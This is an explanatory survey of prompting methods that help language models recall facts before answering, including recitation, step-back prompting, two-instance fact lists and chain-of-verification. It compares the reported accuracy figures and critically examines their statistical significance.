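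One test question asks where the comedian George Lopez was born. Of the eight passages, three led to Mission Hills, two to Los Angeles, and one each to San Fernando, Castle Hill and Canada, so Mission Hills, the correct answer, won the vote. The passages also named several different sets of parents for him.

Su and colleagues also ran the method with one passage and no vote. The table shows their results and those of the other two studies, in percent. A dash means the researchers don't report a figure.

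| Method and model | Test | Direct answering | One passage | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation, UL2 | TriviaQA | 48.73 | 45.70 | 53.42 |
| Recitation, OPT | TriviaQA | 45.90 | 42.63 | 49.02 |
| Generated document, InstructGPT | TriviaQA | 57.5 | 59.0 | – |
| Generated document, InstructGPT | Natural Questions | 20.9 | 28.0 | – |
| Two-stage, 530 billion | TriviaQA | 55.3 | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Two-stage, 530 billion | Natural Questions | 23.0 | 29.5 | 42.0 |
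| Two-stage, 530 billion | WebQuestions | 23.6 | 28.3 | 41.8 |

A single passage made little difference on TriviaQA in any of the three studies, but it added six or seven points on Natural Questions in both studies that measured it. Sun and colleagues suspect that trivia questions already contain a lot of context, so a strong model gains less from writing more. The Google searches that make up Natural Questions are short and vague by comparison.

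The large gains in the last three rows should be discounted somewhat, because the ten similar examples probably supplied facts as well as a pattern to copy. One test question asks who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon came out. The search tool's examples for it include a passage dating the strip from 2 October 1950, which is half of what the model needs. When Su and colleagues gave the large model the passage belonging to the most similar training question, it scored 58.1% on TriviaQA, better than with one passage of its own, although they maintain that the examples are not a source of knowledge. A version with 357 million parameters went from 3.85% to 22.9% on Natural Questions after writing its own passages. A model that small is unlikely to have stored so many answers.

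### Asking for the principle first

Step-back prompting removes detail, whereas a recited passage can surround the answer with it. In *Take a Step Back*, Zheng, Mishra and colleagues (2023) had the model first name the general principle or broader topic behind a question, then reason from that to the answer.

Their physics example asks what happens to the pressure of an ideal gas if its temperature doubles and its volume grows eightfold. A model that starts calculating at once can make mistakes. In the elicitation step, the prompt asks only for the principles involved, and the model writes down the ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*. In the answering step, the prompt tells the model to follow those principles and solve the problem step by step. Pressure is proportional to *T*/*V*, so it falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its original value.

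The researchers tested this on high-school physics and chemistry questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. They used Google's PaLM-2L, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, all released in 2023. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Subject | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Step-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-2L | Physics | 66.4 | 65.0 | 73.2 |
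| PaLM-2L | Chemistry | 70.9 | 75.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4 | Physics | 69.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4 | Chemistry | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | Physics | 51.9 | 59.3 | 64.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | Chemistry | 55.7 | 64.1 | 66.7 |

PaLM-2L gained a good deal from step-back prompting. For GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, "Let's think step by step" gave nearly all the improvement, and the principle added 1.6 points in physics, or about two questions out of 151. The step-back prompt also included a worked example, which "Let's think step by step" did not. When chain of thought was given an example too, Llama 2 scored 68.1% in chemistry with it, higher than with step-back.

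Recalling the right principle was easier than applying it. One worked example was enough to teach models to recall it, and more than 90% of the remaining physics errors came later, mostly in the reasoning and arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, step-back prompting scored 84.3% and chain of thought 84.4%. The principles in those problems are addition and subtraction, which models can use without being prompted to recall them.

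### Stepping back from a date

For time-sensitive questions, the model first asks a broader question. "Estella Leopold went to which school between Aug 1954 and Nov 1954?" becomes a question about her education history, which covers the original and is much easier to look up. On TimeQA, a test of such questions, PaLM-2L's accuracy rose from 41.5% to 68.7%.

This result, often the headline figure for step-back prompting, doesn't measure recall from memory, because Zheng and colleagues used the broader question as a search query and gave the model the retrieved passages. Ordinary retrieval with the original question reached 57.4%, so the broader question added about 11 points. The gain was largest on the harder half of the test, where accuracy rose from 46.8% with ordinary retrieval to 62.3%.

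The same trick might well help a model search its own memory, though the TimeQA experiment didn't test this. A biography is more likely to list someone's schools in order than to mention where she was in the autumn of 1954, which is the same argument as the one about pi.

### Cost, and which questions suit each form

A short statement usually supplies one missing link, such as the fact that clams have a bivalve shell. This suits commonsense questions, where the model needs a hint more than a lot of information. It works poorly for obscure names, because a model that can write the one relevant sentence can usually give the name too. A recited passage brings up neighbouring facts in the order a document would give them, which suits names, dates and places that an encyclopedia covers. A general principle brings up no specific facts, and suits problems where the difficulty is choosing a method.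 *A Survey of Query Optimization in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise recommends step-back prompting for questions that require domain expertise.

The amount of computation depends more on the number of samples than on whether the model writes short facts, passages or principles. Liu and colleagues' 20 statements could run to 1,280 tokens, while Yu and colleagues estimate 55 tokens for one generated document. Eight passages of 100 words come to roughly 1,000 tokens, and the model must also read ten worked examples, including their passages, every time it answers. Su and colleagues describe the extra samples as free because they run in parallel, which avoids extra waiting time but still takes more computation. Step-back needs only a few sentences of principle and a single pass, and most of its tokens go to the reasoning that follows. Longer text also gives the model more chances to make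 errors.

Recited passages and general principles don't help with every question. Zheng and colleagues point out that there is no broader principle to step back to when someone asks who was president of the United States in 2000, and that a question about the speed of light already asks for the basic fact. Reciting a passage from memory also doesn't help when the answer has changed since the model was trained, as with the world's top-ranked tennis player. A search is better in such cases.

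## One prompt, two prompts or two separate instances

Recitation, generated documents and step-back prompting all use one prompt for the preparatory text and another for the answer. Yu, An and Schubert tested whether that split matters by comparing PREP, their two-instance design, with three designs that use a single conversation. They published PREP in 2024 and revised the study with larger samples in 2025.

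### Four ways to ask for the same facts

In the one-prompt design, a single message contains the question and instructions to list the specific facts that seem most relevant before answering, and to end with "my answer is" and a letter. The model writes the list and the answer in one response, so its input when it answers includes the question, the instructions and the list.

The other three designs all start with the first message from the magnifying-glass example, which asks only for the list and tells the model not to answer. They differ in how the researchers then ask for the answer.

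- In the two-prompt design, a second message in the same conversation tells the model to consider the question using common sense and the information. The model sees the question once, at the top, and the list once, as its own earlier reply.
- In the pasted-back design, the second message also contains a copy of the list, introduced as facts relevant to the question. The model now sees the list twice, once as its own reply and once as the user's text. The question still appears only at the top.
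- In the two-instance design, a new conversation opens with the list, introduced as facts relevant to a question the user is about to ask. The question follows, and then the same instruction as before. The model sees the list once, as the user's text, and no trace of the first request.

The models always took the most probable token, so the same first message always produced the same list. For example, Phi-3's five statements about magnifying glasses are identical in the transcripts of all three designs. Any difference in accuracy between those designs therefore comes from the answering step.

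### The scores

The researchers used three open models from 2024: Phi-3, and the 35-billion-parameter Aya 23 and Command-R, both from Cohere. To fit the models on one graphics card, they ran compressed versions that store each weight in three or four bits. All three models are far behind current ones. Smaller models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, did no better than guessing on the shared-materials test.

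That test has 100 questions, which the researchers picked by hand from a database of objects, their parts and their materials. Each question names one object and asks which of two others is less likely to share a material with it, so a random guess is right half the time. For a cape, the options are a bean bag chair, which also contains fabric, and a spring doorstop, which shares no material with it.

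The other tests are 500-question samples from CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA and OpenBookQA. StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions depend on unstated facts. The table gives average accuracy over the three models, in percent. Plan-and-solve is a longer prompt, similar to "Let's think step by step", that tells the model to make a plan and then carry it out.

| Design | Shared materials | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA |
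|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 58.67 | 76.93 | 72.73 | 86.67 |
| Chain of thought | 65.33 | 73.20 | 72.07 | 84.53 |
| Plan-and-solve | 67.00 | 71.07 | 74.80 | 84.80 |
| One-prompt | 65.67 | 73.40 | 74.73 | 86.00 |
| Two-prompt | 59.67 | 74.53 | 74.53 | 83.07 |
| Pasted-back | 64.00 | 75.20 | 74.47 | 85.27 |
| Two-instance | 67.67 | 77.67 | 76.33 | 88.33 |

The study's own summary gives 76.44 for the two-instance design on StrategyQA, but its three per-model scores average 76.33.

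The two-instance design had the highest average on every test, and the researchers conclude that the second instance is necessary. The three designs that stay in one conversation often did worse than direct answering, and all three did worse on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

### Which gaps are larger than chance

A score on 100 questions depends partly on which questions the researchers picked. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies with that choice. It is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 100, it is 0.048, or about 5 percentage points for each model.

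On shared materials, the two-instance design scores 9.0 points higher than direct answering and 8.0 points higher than the two-prompt design. Its other leads are all under 5 points: 3.7 over the pasted-back design, 2.3 over chain of thought, 2.0 over the one-prompt design and 0.7 (two answers out of 300) over plan-and-solve.

Averaging three models reduces the random error, but comparing two uncertain scores increases it again. If all 300 answers were independent, a gap would have to be about 7.7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the gaps of 8.0 and 9.0 just pass. This calculation is rough because the three models answered the same questions, and the same ones were probably hard for all of them. A better test would count only the questions on which two designs disagree, but the study doesn't report one.

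By the same calculation, the threshold on the 500-question samples is about 3 points for CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA and 2.4 for OpenBookQA. The two-instance design beats the one-prompt design by 4.3 points on CommonsenseQA, which is clearly above the threshold, but by 1.6 on StrategyQA and 2.3 on OpenBookQA, which are below it. It beats direct answering by 3.6 points on StrategyQA, 1.7 on OpenBookQA and only 0.7 on CommonsenseQA, or 11 answers out of 1,500.

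The averages also don't show how much the results depend on one model. This table gives each model's score on shared materials, first with the general prompts and then with prompts tailored to the test. The tailored prompts ask for each object's parts and the material of each part.

| Design | Phi-3, general | Aya 23, general | Command-R, general | Phi-3, tailored | Aya 23, tailored | Command-R, tailored |
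|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-prompt | 73 | 68 | 56 | 65 | 58 | 64 |
| Two-prompt | 71 | 62 | 46 | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| Pasted-back | 70 | 64 | 58 | 61 | 68 | 60 |
| Two-instance | 70 | 67 | 66 | 62 | 71 | 74 |

With general prompts, Phi-3 and Aya 23 both did slightly better with one prompt than with two instances. The two-instance design's lead comes entirely from Command-R, which gained ten points. Command-R did better with two instances than with any of the other three designs on all four tests, while the other two models were less consistent. Cohere optimised Command-R for answering from retrieved documents, which a pasted fact list resembles, so the design may suit models trained this way more than others.

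The 2024 results, which come from smaller samples, are another reason for caution. Yu, An and Schubert used 200 questions per published test in that version, and the two-instance design beat the one-prompt design on CommonsenseQA by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.3 in the revision. On OpenBookQA, the two-instance design scored exactly the same as direct answering for each of the three models (87, 85 and 85.5), which is either a coincidence or a copying error.

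### Right answers that don't follow from the facts

The magnifying-glass question is an example of a one-question gain. Phi-3 chose the answer in the key, the contact lens, only under the two-prompt and two-instance designs. It chose the doorstop with every other method, including chain of thought and plan-and-solve.

Phi-3's fact list pointed to the doorstop as the answer. Under the pasted-back design, Phi-3 followed the list, noting that contact lenses and some magnifying glasses can both be plastic, and the researchers marked its answer wrong. Under the two-instance design, it left out the statement that contact lenses are usually plastic and so chose the contact lens.

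Under the two-prompt design, one of the ten extra statements is that the materials of a magnifying glass are uncommon in doorstops, which also favours the doorstop. Phi-3 then chose the contact lens without explanation. So neither of the two correct answers follows from the text above it. The one-prompt list came closest to the facts on which the answer key seems to depend. It included that a magnifying glass has a frame and that doorstops can be metal, but not what the frame is made of.

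One question in StrategyQA is whether cactus fruit is an important menu item for a restaurant inspired by Cuauhtémoc. With chain of thought, Phi-3 correctly identified Cuauhtémoc as an Aztec emperor and considered what such a restaurant might serve, but concluded "It depends", which the researchers counted as not answering. In the two-instance design, Phi-3's fact list treated Cuauhtémoc as a place with local produce and local customers, but the second instance still gave the correct answer, "yes".

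The researchers present this as a gain in confidence. Phi-3 gave no definite answer to 21 of the 500 StrategyQA questions with chain of thought and to 8 with two instances. A model that gives more definite answers on a yes-or-no test will score higher even if its knowledge is the same, so the 13 additional answers could account for up to 2.6 of the 11.6 points between the two methods.

### Facts from the user, or a question in a better place

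In the 2024 version, Yu, An and Schubert explained their design by the common observation that language models seem to give more credence to a user's text than to their own. Pasting the list into a new conversation makes it look as if the user wrote it. The revised version puts more weight on the models' training to follow users' instructions. In both explanations, the facts work better because they appear to come from the user.

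The second instance has the same weights as the first, so any difference in its answers must come from its input. That input differs from the input in the other designs in more ways than who appears to have written the facts.

| Design, with general prompts | The list appears as | Copies of the list | The question comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-prompt | the model's text | 1 | before the facts |
| Two-prompt | the model's text | 1 | before the facts |
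| Pasted-back | both | 2 | before the facts |
| Two-instance | the user's text | 1 | after the facts |

Only the two-instance design puts the question after the facts, next to the instruction to answer. In the two-prompt and pasted-back designs, the question is several paragraphs earlier, above an instruction not to answer it. The researchers first tried a version of Phi-3 with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and under the two-prompt design on OpenBookQA it sometimes replied that it could not answer without seeing the question. They attributed this to the limit and switched to versions with higher limits. But a question and a short list of facts take up a few hundred tokens at most, so the more likely cause is that the second message didn't repeat the question.

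Other experiments show that the order can matter a great deal. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 open models of up to 9 billion parameters a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3% accuracy when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came last, which is about what they scored with no passage.

This happens because each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. A model that reads the options before the passage therefore processes the options without the passage, and can connect the two only when it answers. Ok and Lee confirmed this by putting the passage first but blocking the options from drawing on it, which cut accuracy from 69.3% to 42.5%. Repeating the options after the passage recovered 8.2 of the 14.7 points lost by putting the options first.

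The effect is probably smaller in the fact-list experiment. Ok and Lee's main test took the most probable answer letter as the model's answer, whereas Phi-3, Aya 23 and Command-R could write an explanation first. When Ok and Lee let their models reason step by step, the gap halved to 7.5 points. The gap also varied with passage length, from 6 to 7 points at about 70 tokens to more than 20 points at about 200 to 300 tokens. A typical fact list falls between those lengths. Even a gap of a few points could explain most of the two-instance design's lead over the pasted-back design.

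Restating the question below the list would be easy to test, though the evidence on repetition is mixed. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent the whole prompt twice to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With reasoning off, accuracy improved significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never fell significantly. When they asked the models to think step by step, 22 of 28 comparisons showed no significant change. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, three or five times, and found no significant improvement, although some models gained up to 6%.

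### Prompts tailored to the question

The tailored prompts supply part of the missing control. In the two-prompt, pasted-back and two-instance designs, the first message now asks only for the parts and materials of the three objects. The question first appears in the second message, after the facts.

Two instances still did best, averaging 69.00% against 63.00% for the pasted-back design and 60.67% for the two-prompt design. Position can't explain those gaps. The comparison with the pasted-back design is the cleanest in the study because the final message is identical in both, and the only difference is that the pasted-back conversation still contains the first request and the model's reply.

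That doesn't fit well with the idea that models trust users more, because the list arrives in the user's message in both designs, so both should benefit. Moving from the two-prompt design to the pasted-back one does change who supplies the facts, and it gained 2.3 points on average, or seven answers out of 300. Aya 23 gained eight answers, Phi-3 gained one and Command-R lost two.

The researchers think the second copy cancels the benefit because repeating information harms accuracy. But with general prompts, the pasted-back design did better than the two-prompt design on three of the four tests and matched it on StrategyQA, so the extra copy did no visible harm with those prompts. The 6-point gap may also be due to chance, since it falls short of the 7.7-point threshold and 14 of the 18 extra right answers came from Command-R.

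Tailoring the prompt had little overall effect. It raised the average from 67.67% to 69.00%, or four answers, in the two-instance design, and lowered it from 65.67% to 62.33% in the one-prompt design. Command-R did better with the tailored prompt in all four designs, while Phi-3 did worse in all four, by 8 to 11 points. The tailored prompt asks for what the magnifying-glass question needs, a list of parts that would include the frame or handle. But in the designs with two steps, the model writes that list without being told what it is for, so it can't choose the materials that matter.

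A tailored prompt also requires the user to know in advance which facts will decide the question. The general prompt lets the model choose the facts, and with two instances it scored only 1.3 points lower.

### How models treat their own words

A direct test of the researchers' explanation would present the same statements in the same place, once as the model's text and once as the user's. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) came close to this by putting identical errors into a model's own output and into text from outside. Models often left errors in their own output that they corrected in outside text. The rate of such misses averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the rate by 89.3%, so the models had the knowledge to notice it.

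This supports splitting the steps, but for almost the opposite reason to the one Yu, An and Schubert give. If the pattern carries over to fact lists, a second instance would help because it is more likely to question a false statement, not because it believes the list more readily.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that models also rely too heavily on their earlier replies. Of 729 GPT-5.2 replies in real conversations, 14.3% carried over something they should have dropped, and 27 replies repeated or built on a false fact from an earlier one. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated filler of the same length, the problem disappeared in every case they retested.

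That result isn't very surprising, since the filler no longer contained the mistakes and GPT-5.2 had nothing to carry over. It does rule out the length of the conversation as the cause. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier messages, as though it had written the filler itself. This hints that labelling the replies as the model's own may matter, but the study didn't test the same replies under the user's name, so it doesn't show whether the label has an effect.

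Huang and colleagues also replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, and the new replies were often at least as good as those written with the full history. The two-instance design similarly passes on the list and drops the rest of the conversation.

### Checking a draft in a separate prompt

Using separate prompts has a clearer benefit when the second checks the answer to the first. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Meta's Llama 65B correct its own answers in four steps. The model drafted an answer, wrote questions to test the draft, answered them, and then wrote a revised answer.

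One of their examples is a request for politicians born in New York. ChatGPT's draft includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the revised list leaves her out.

The researchers varied how much of the earlier text the model could see while it answered the checking questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers them in response to a single prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers the questions from a new prompt that leaves out the draft. In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, so the model sees neither the draft nor its other answers.

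| Test | Measure | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of people by profession and birthplace | Precision | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories | Precision | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Closed-book questions with several answers | F1 | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 |
| Biographies | FactScore | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 |

Precision is the share of listed names that are right, and F1 also accounts for right answers the model missed. FactScore is the percentage of statements in a biography that an automatic checker can support. A dash marks a version the researchers didn't test.

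Hiding the draft helped on all four tests, but much of the gain came from checking in any form. The list tests have only 56 and 55 questions, so the difference between the two-step and factored versions means little. On the first test, the two-step version cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per question, but also cut right names from 0.59 to 0.38.

Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that a model tends to repeat its own false statements when they are in its context. In their first test, about 17% of the names in the model's drafts were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate checking questions correctly.

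This protection doesn't transfer directly to the two-instance design, which passes the whole fact list to the second instance, including any false statements. To get it, a user would have to turn each listed fact into a question, such as "What are contact lenses made of?", and ask it in a fresh conversation before the answering step. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones, with precision of 0.22 versus 0.19 on the Wikipedia lists in the factored version. The researchers saw that ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained.

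### Rephrasing the question in one step or two

The same choice arises when the model first writes a clearer version of the question. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noticed in *Rephrase and Respond* that GPT-4 often misread questions that seemed clear to people. When asked whether someone was born in an "even month", it sometimes took the phrase to mean a month with an even number of days.

"Rephrase and Respond" tests a one-step prompt that adds "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond." Across ten tasks, it raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 64.95% to 89.77%. The gain was large on artificial tasks such as joining the last letters of four names, where accuracy rose from 21.36% to 86.82%. On CommonsenseQA, where the questions were already clear, GPT-4 answered only three more questions correctly out of 220.

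In the two-step version, one model rewrites the question, then a second prompt gives both the original and the rewritten question and asks for an answer. The study's sample transcripts don't show that splitting the task works better. Asked whether Barack Obama was born on an even day, GPT-4 answered correctly in one step. In two steps, it wrote that he was born on 4 August 1961 but that this was not an even day. For Leonardo da Vinci, who was born on 15 April, only the two-step answer was correct.

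Using one prompt has the advantage that the model can reason through the problem before it answers, which splitting the task can prevent. When GPT-4 was asked whether a coin was still heads up after two people flipped it, its one-step rephrasing of the question worked through the flips and so solved the problem. A fact list written with one prompt can turn into reasoning in the same way, but an instruction to write only the list prevents this.

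Unlike a single prompt, the two-step version allows a different model for each step. When GPT-4 rewrote the questions for Vicuna-13B, a much weaker model, Vicuna scored 55.00% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 51.36% when it used its own rewrites. Generated knowledge prompting, introduced in 2021, also used two models, with GPT-3 writing statements for T5.

### Advice in prompting guides, and the cost of a second call

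Two popular guides recommend the split without offering evidence on accuracy. Kuka prefers separate prompts because they produce longer text, but the guide's own example doesn't show this. Its blog post about the Kermode bear runs to about 117 words with one prompt and about 89 with two, though the second prompt did ask for one paragraph. Microsoft's scripting guide implements the recipe in code, with one call that writes five facts about a file and another that writes a paragraph from them.

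Someone using a model to write a blog post may want to read the facts, correct them and delete the dull ones before the model uses them, and any design that pauses between the steps allows this. For questions with one right answer, the evidence for splitting the steps is that it scored a few points higher with three models from 2024.

The two-prompt, pasted-back and two-instance designs each need two calls to the model instead of one, and the second can't start until the first has finished because it needs the list. Chain-of-verification needs even more calls, but the model can answer its checking questions in parallel because they don't depend on one another.

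A second call doesn't always produce more text. On the magnifying-glass question, Phi-3 wrote about 290 words with one prompt and about 185 with two instances (105 of facts and 80 of answer), because the instruction to write only the list kept the list short.

Staying in one conversation can save some computation, because the software can reuse its work on text it has already processed. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) compared separate calls with a single conversation on longer chains of prompts for coding, mathematics and question answering. On HotpotQA, one chain cost an estimated $1.44 with separate calls to GPT-4o mini and $0.53 in a single conversation, but its score fell from 72.1 to 68.4. A shorter chain scored 73.5 and cost $0.28 either way. When the researchers timed the shorter chain on a coding test with Qwen3-8B, an open model, separate calls took 4.3 seconds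 per problem and the single conversation took 4.8. With a fact list of a hundred words, the saving would be negligible. Most of the extra delay comes from writing the list, which the one-prompt design also requires.

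## How writing related facts helps a model recall an answer

Splitting the work between prompts changes how a model uses a fact list, but it doesn't explain why a list helps at all. Models answer more questions correctly when they write something first, even when the question requires no reasoning. One such question asks for the year in which Mary Engle Pennington, an American chemist, entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The improvement is puzzling because the year is either part of a model's parametric knowledge or it isn't, and writing something first shouldn't change that.

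Gekhman and colleagues studied the puzzle with three models that let a user switch reasoning on or off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. All three date from 2025, and newer models have since surpassed them. Each model uses the same weights in both modes, so the comparison holds its stored knowledge constant.

The researchers took their closed-book questions from two collections. SimpleQA Verified contains hard questions with short answers. EntityQuestions fills in templates such as "Who is the author of", followed by a title. They kept only the four of its 24 templates that ask for an author, a spouse, a record label or a manufacturer. They dropped templates with few possible answers, such as the one for a person's profession, because a model can score well on those by naming a common answer.

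### What a model can reach in many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt doesn't distinguish a model that can't produce the right answer from one that usually produces something else first. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If the right answer has probability *p* on each attempt, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The table works this out for three invented values of *p*.

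| Chance of the right answer per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 89% | 100% |

If reasoning raised the probability of an answer from 0.02 to 0.2, pass@1 would be ten times higher, but pass@100 would rise only from 87% to nearly 100%, because the model could already reach the answer given enough attempts. If reasoning raised the probability from 0.0001 to 0.02, pass@100 would jump from 1% to 87%. A gap at large *k* therefore means that reasoning lets the model produce answers it would otherwise almost never give. Gekhman and colleagues found such gaps for all three models on both collections.

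Training can instead make a model more likely to give correct answers that it previously gave only rarely. *Beyond Reasoning* trained three small models from 2024 to recall facts without any reasoning. A trained model often did as well in one or two attempts as the untrained model did in 16 or 32, but the untrained model could usually reach the same facts within 256 attempts.

Pass@k measures whether any of k attempts gives the right answer, but someone with a hundred different answers still doesn't know which is right. In *Beyond Reasoning*, taking the most common of 32 direct answers brought only marginal gains, because a right answer that turns up only once or twice loses the vote. For such a question, text before the answer helps only if it makes the right answer more probable.

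### Extra computation

One explanation is that writing facts gives the model more computation before it answers. A model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, and each run can use the results of earlier ones, so writing 500 tokens first adds 500 runs, whatever those tokens are.

To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced each of Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with the phrase "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer. Accuracy was 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%. Ordinary traces led to the right answer 27.9% and 56.9% of the time on nearly the same questions, so on a single attempt the filler came within two percentage points of real reasoning.

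The Pennington question is one of their examples. With reasoning off, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019. With reasoning on, it correctly answered 2018, although its trace only restated the question and planned a search it couldn't run. Filler of the same length also produced 2018, while a single short piece of filler produced a wrong answer. The wrong answer suggests that switching to reasoning mode wasn't enough by itself and that the length mattered. But a model could easily choose correctly between neighbouring years by luck, so the averages are better evidence than this case.

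On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit of filler grew with its length up to 2,048 tokens, then fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler helped as much as the real traces.

A fact list also adds tokens before the answer, so comparing it with direct answering counts any benefit of the extra computation as a benefit of the facts. A fair test would also compare the list with filler of the same length, which few of the studies from 2021 to 2024 did. This problem is probably smaller for the models in those studies, though. Gekhman and colleagues cite early experiments in which filler didn't help models that wrote out their reasoning on request, and later ones in which researchers had to train models to use it. Their explanation is that reasoning models learn to use the extra tokens during training.

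### Facts taken from the trace

The other explanation is factual priming, the effect by which writing related facts makes the right answer easier to recall. To isolate it, Gekhman and colleagues had to separate the facts in a trace from everything else in it, above all from the answer. They used Gemini models for this and worked in three steps:

1. The model copied out every self-contained fact in the trace. "The capital of Iceland is Reykjavik" would count, but a plan such as "Search engines are best for this" would not.
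2. It removed facts that only repeated information from the question.
3. It removed statements that linked the answer to the question. The researchers ran this step once for the correct answer and once for the answer the model had given, since the two could differ.

They then gave the remaining facts back to Gemini 2.5 Flash in two ways. With reasoning off, they added the list to the prompt as additional context, with an instruction to ignore it if it was unhelpful. With reasoning on, the list replaced the reasoning trace. Each version had its own filler of similar length. For the prompt version, the filler was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context", repeated.

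Related facts clearly helped more than filler, both in the prompt and in place of the reasoning trace. They helped more in place of the trace. On EntityQuestions, replacing the trace with a list of facts worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text.

The third step left in facts that mentioned the answer without saying that it was the answer. For example, a list might name the right author as the writer of some other book. Such a mention could help just by showing the model the name. The researchers checked this with a stricter filter that removed every fact containing the answer. The benefit shrank, so some of it came from seeing the name, but the list still did considerably better than filler.

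### The tenth king of Nepal

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the tenth king of Nepal when the earlier kings were listed first. Without that list, it answered Jitari Malla, a medieval ruler from long before the Shah dynasty, whose kings the question means. The list made clear which line of kings to count, and after nine Shah kings in order, "Birendra" is the natural continuation. With filler in place of the facts, the model named a king from the right dynasty, but not the tenth.

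Gekhman and colleagues call this a classic example of factual priming, but it is an unusually favourable one. Kings come in a fixed order, and by listing them the model also counted them, which is a small piece of reasoning. Most questions have no sequence to continue. For Pennington, the nearest equivalent might be other inventors who joined the Hall of Fame in the same year, but a model that can list those by year may well already know the answer.

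These experiments are good evidence that related facts help recall, but they don't show that any particular prompt will produce facts as helpful as these. All the facts came from the model's own reasoning traces, and no one had instructed the model to list them. With reasoning off, the set-up is close to a two-instance design, since the model receives the list in its prompt, but a reasoning model wrote that list while working toward an answer. A model working toward Birendra as its answer will tend to bring up facts connected with him, and deleting the sentence that names him doesn't undo that selection. A model that lists facts on request, with reasoning off, isn't already working toward an answer in this way. Preet and colleagues found no benefit from requested background documents with reasoning off, though they tested multiple-choice questions, where recall matters less.

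### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Priming helps only if the model has stored the answer. Calderon and colleagues tested storage and recall separately for each fact.

One of their facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the Wikipedia passage about the band, cut off just before Paterson's name, and asked it to continue. They also ended the same passage with a question about the bassist. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. The answer to two was the bassist and the answer to the other two was the band, with one formal and one conversational wording in each pair.

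Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if it gave more correct answers than incorrect ones. The researchers counted a fact as stored if the model passed at least one of the two storage tests, and as known if it passed all four recall questions.

The storage test resembles priming. The passage mentions Glasgow, 1985 and the other three members of Love and Money, but not Bobby Paterson. If a model can name him after reading the passage but not when asked directly, the related facts helped it recall his name. However, the passage is true and comes from outside the model, while a list of facts the model writes itself may contain errors.

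The test for knowing a fact is also stricter than the test for storing it, which makes the gap between them look larger. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on the direct questions, which ask for the thing mentioned second in the source, and 74% on the reversed ones, but only about 65% on both. Some recall failures are therefore facts that GPT-5 gets right in one direction. The researchers required both directions because knowledge shouldn't depend on how someone asks, and their main findings held with other pass marks, including one of 0.99 for both storage and recall.

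### What thinking recovers

Calderon and colleagues repeated the recall questions with thinking, meaning either a reasoning model's trace or a prompted chain of thought. They always tested storage without thinking, so that a model couldn't reason its way to a fact it had never stored. The table shows the percentage of facts in each group for seven of their 13 models. The last column covers the stored facts that a model couldn't recall directly and gives the share it recovered with thinking.

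| Model | Not stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Stored but not recalled | Share recovered by thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 21 |
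| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 11 |

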